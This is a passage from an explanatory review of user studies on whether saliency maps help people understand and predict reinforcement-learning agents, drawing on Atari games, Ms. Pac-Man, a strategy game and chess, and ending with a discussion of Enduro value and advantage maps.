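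Students also said what visual information each agent mainly used. For the hint-reliant agent, 67.7% named the ball before seeing the maps, and the same share named the hint pixels afterwards. At least three of the students who identified the hint pixels still didn't choose the control agent as more robust. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. Greydanus and colleagues think this was because its maps highlighted the paddle, the ball and the bricks together. Nobody knows what that agent mainly used, so the students' answers could have become more or less accurate.

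The cue in this test was easy for viewers to spot because it was visible, separate from the game's objects, and irrelevant to normal play. Maier and colleagues point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, which they could do because they had inserted the cue themselves. The shortcut in Pong was harder to spot because it used the opponent's paddle, which viewers expect a good player to watch.

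### Predicting the next move

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer, Li and colleagues tested object-masking maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent on 40 people. Participants first watched a five-second clip and judged whether three frames of saliency maps came from it. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They then watched other clips that stopped just before an important move and predicted where the agent would go. Half of them saw ordinary screenshots after the clip and half saw maps. The two groups were almost equally accurate, at 56.5% with screenshots and 58.0% with maps.

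The results varied widely between clips. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Of the people who saw screenshots, 75% predicted it would go for the cherry, while 60% of those who saw maps correctly predicted it would go down. The map helped here because the agent's preference differed from what a person would want. The map also didn't show what each object was, which may have made the cherry less tempting. In another clip, the people who saw screenshots did better.

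Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a longer experiment with 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent chose which of four areas to attack at each of 14 decisions. One group saw only the play, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw the play with "reward bars", and a fourth saw the play with both. The reward bars split the agent's predicted future reward into six kinds, such as damage to enemy forts. The researchers told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which invites people to treat saliency as human gaze.

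At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. Only the group with both maps and bars did significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The difference between everyone who saw maps and everyone who didn't was suggestive at best (p = 0.086). The same comparison for reward bars gave p = 0.012. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. About half of all participants had seen them, so this split could easily be due to chance.

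Participants also had to predict each decision before seeing its explanation. Maps could therefore help only by teaching people how the agent worked in general, but no group improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. On three other decisions, people who saw both maps and bars did worst and those who saw neither did best. Some people who saw both described trying to account for everything they had seen, while people without explanations could use a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

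### Choosing which moments to show

A saliency map explains one moment of play, so someone has to choose which moments to show. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues separated the effect of this choice from the effect of the maps. They trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent with the ordinary game reward, one with rewards only for power pills, and one that lost extra points when a ghost caught it. They then made short video summaries of each agent's play for 133 people recruited online.

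Some video summaries showed randomly chosen moments. Others showed moments with a large action gap, skipping any that looked too similar to those already chosen. Half the participants saw relevance maps laid over the videos in green, made with the rule that passes relevance only to the largest contributor. All participants chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf, picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, and described each agent's strategy.

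| | Random moments | Random moments with maps | Large action gaps | Large action gaps with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Score for picking objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Score for describing strategy | not given | not given | 1.50 | 2.13 |

The researchers ran nine tests of the maps' effects, including effects on people's satisfaction, and none of the results was statistically significant. The closest to significance were the rise from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062) and the better descriptions (p = 0.088). The drop from 1.50 to 0.73 deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. The researchers tested only for improvement, so the reported p-value of 0.965 reflects a difference in the opposite direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, so the evidence that maps harmed people's performance on this task is about as strong as the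 evidence that they helped on the other two.

The choice of moments had a clearer effect. Among people who saw no maps, those shown moments with large action gaps did significantly better than those shown random moments, both at choosing between agents and at picking objects.

The descriptions were better mainly because people wrote that the agent attended to the area around Pac-Man. This was directly visible in the maps, and two of the researchers had written the answer key, so the score partly measures whether people could repeat what the maps showed them.

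Many participants seem to have made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of their explanations mentioned the green highlighting when they analysed a single agent, and fewer still when they compared two. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its saliency was spread over many areas, which they took to mean that it considered more information. The researchers thought the agent hadn't learned what was important. People with AI training did better with maps, but each group had only four or five of them. A later study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), cited these results and kept the summaries but replaced the maps with a breakdown of expected rewards.

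### Chess moves and hidden goals

Maps have shown their clearest benefit in chess. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gave 40 skilled players 15 puzzles, each with either no map or one of three maps explaining the move of the chess program Stockfish. The researchers made the maps by removing pieces and measuring the effect with SARFA, with the formula of Greydanus and colleagues, or with that of Iyer and colleagues, which records the change in the chosen move's Q-value.

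| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus formula | Iyer formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.5 s | 67.0 s | 71.0 s | 102.3 s |

Players did better with SARFA than with no map, and much worse with the other two. Puri and colleagues write that the Iyer maps were marginally better than no map, but their table shows the opposite. They don't give significance tests. If they divided the attempts evenly, each percentage is based on about 150 attempts, so differences this large are hard to attribute to chance alone.

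Puri and colleagues give an example in which the other two formulas mark the white queen, which matters for the position but has little to do with the move Stockfish chose. They also observed that the Greydanus maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. The Iyer maps highlighted few pieces and did worst, so a map with few highlights helps only if the highlighted pieces matter for the move.

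This experiment measured how well saliency maps work as hints. Players tried to find the best move using maps from a program that plays far better than they do. The players didn't have to decide whether the program was reliable.

The same SARFA method did not help people identify an agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), Towers, Du and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from one of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent in a similar situation, 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards, 28.7% with a description of its next action, and 22.5% with a SARFA map.

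Overall, people's accuracy with the maps was indistinguishable from guessing, but their errors followed a pattern. The most common answer for every goal was wrong. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the objects people consider important for a goal differ from those the networks rely on. The question was also a poor match for SARFA, which explains the next action, while a goal becomes apparent over many actions. Agents with opposite goals may both depend on the nearest ghost, one to avoid it and the other to run into it.

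### Convincing maps and correct maps

A map is convincing if people believe the explanation they draw from it. Researchers often measure this with ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, asked 65 graduate students whether gradient maps of image classifiers gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. People can answer yes to both questions even if the map has nothing to do with the network. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier experiment with text in which highlighting words increased people's trust in a program's predictions, even when the words were chosen at random.

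People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In the study by Towers and colleagues, participants' sense of understanding didn't correlate with their accuracy for any of the four explanations, and they were generally overconfident.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps for image classifiers. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often made no difference or even made it worse. Computational measures of the maps' fidelity typically didn't predict how useful they would be to people. When people had to judge the classifier, the maps usually helped only if the classifier had made a mistake.

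In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), saliency maps made people better at predicting a classifier's errors but worse at predicting its correct answers. The paper's explanation is that people tend to assume a classifier will recognise whatever they do, and seeing a map reminds them that it works differently.

Maps can help people catch more errors just by making them more suspicious in general. Suppose a classifier is right in 80 of 100 cases. Someone who always expects it to be right predicts 80 cases correctly but misses all 20 errors. If maps make this person expect an error in a random 30% of cases, they will catch 6 of the 20 errors but predict only 56 of the 80 correct answers, so their correct predictions fall from 80 to 62. This objection applies less to the Breakout survey because students had to compare two agents,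 and being more suspicious of both would not have made them favour the control agent.

Saliency maps helped viewers most when they drew attention to something viewers didn't expect the agent to use, such as the hint pixels, or corrected a natural guess, as with the cherry. The maps helped little when several plausible objects were bright at once, because viewers couldn't tell from the map how the agent combined those objects or what it would do next.

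### Looking at the two Enduro maps

The Enduro maps mostly highlight the road, the horizon and the car ahead, which is where a viewer would expect a good driver to look. This makes the maps easy to believe, regardless of how the network uses those regions.

The displayed score is the exception, because it sits apart from the road and has no obvious use in steering. It resembles the hint pixels and is the detail most likely to make a viewer suspicious. But it is bright in the value map, and the trained agent doesn't need the value stream to choose its moves. A viewer would need to look at the advantage map instead to judge whether the agent steers by the score.

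Printing the two maps side by side makes this mistake easier to make. The chess players did worse with maps that marked pieces important to the position but not to the move, and a value map can likewise highlight parts of the Enduro screen that matter to the state's value but not to the choice of action. The advantage map is a better starting point for predicting the agent's next action, but even it doesn't show whether the agent will go left or right.

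The faint advantage map can also be read in opposite ways. One viewer may think the agent is efficiently ignoring what doesn't matter, and another may think it isn't watching the road. The caption leads viewers to the first reading. To test whether the maps add anything to the caption, researchers could show one group the real maps and another group maps from an untrained network, with the same caption, and ask both what the agent will do when a car appears in the next lane. If both groups were equally confident and equally accurate, the real maps would have convinced people without helping them predict what the agent does.
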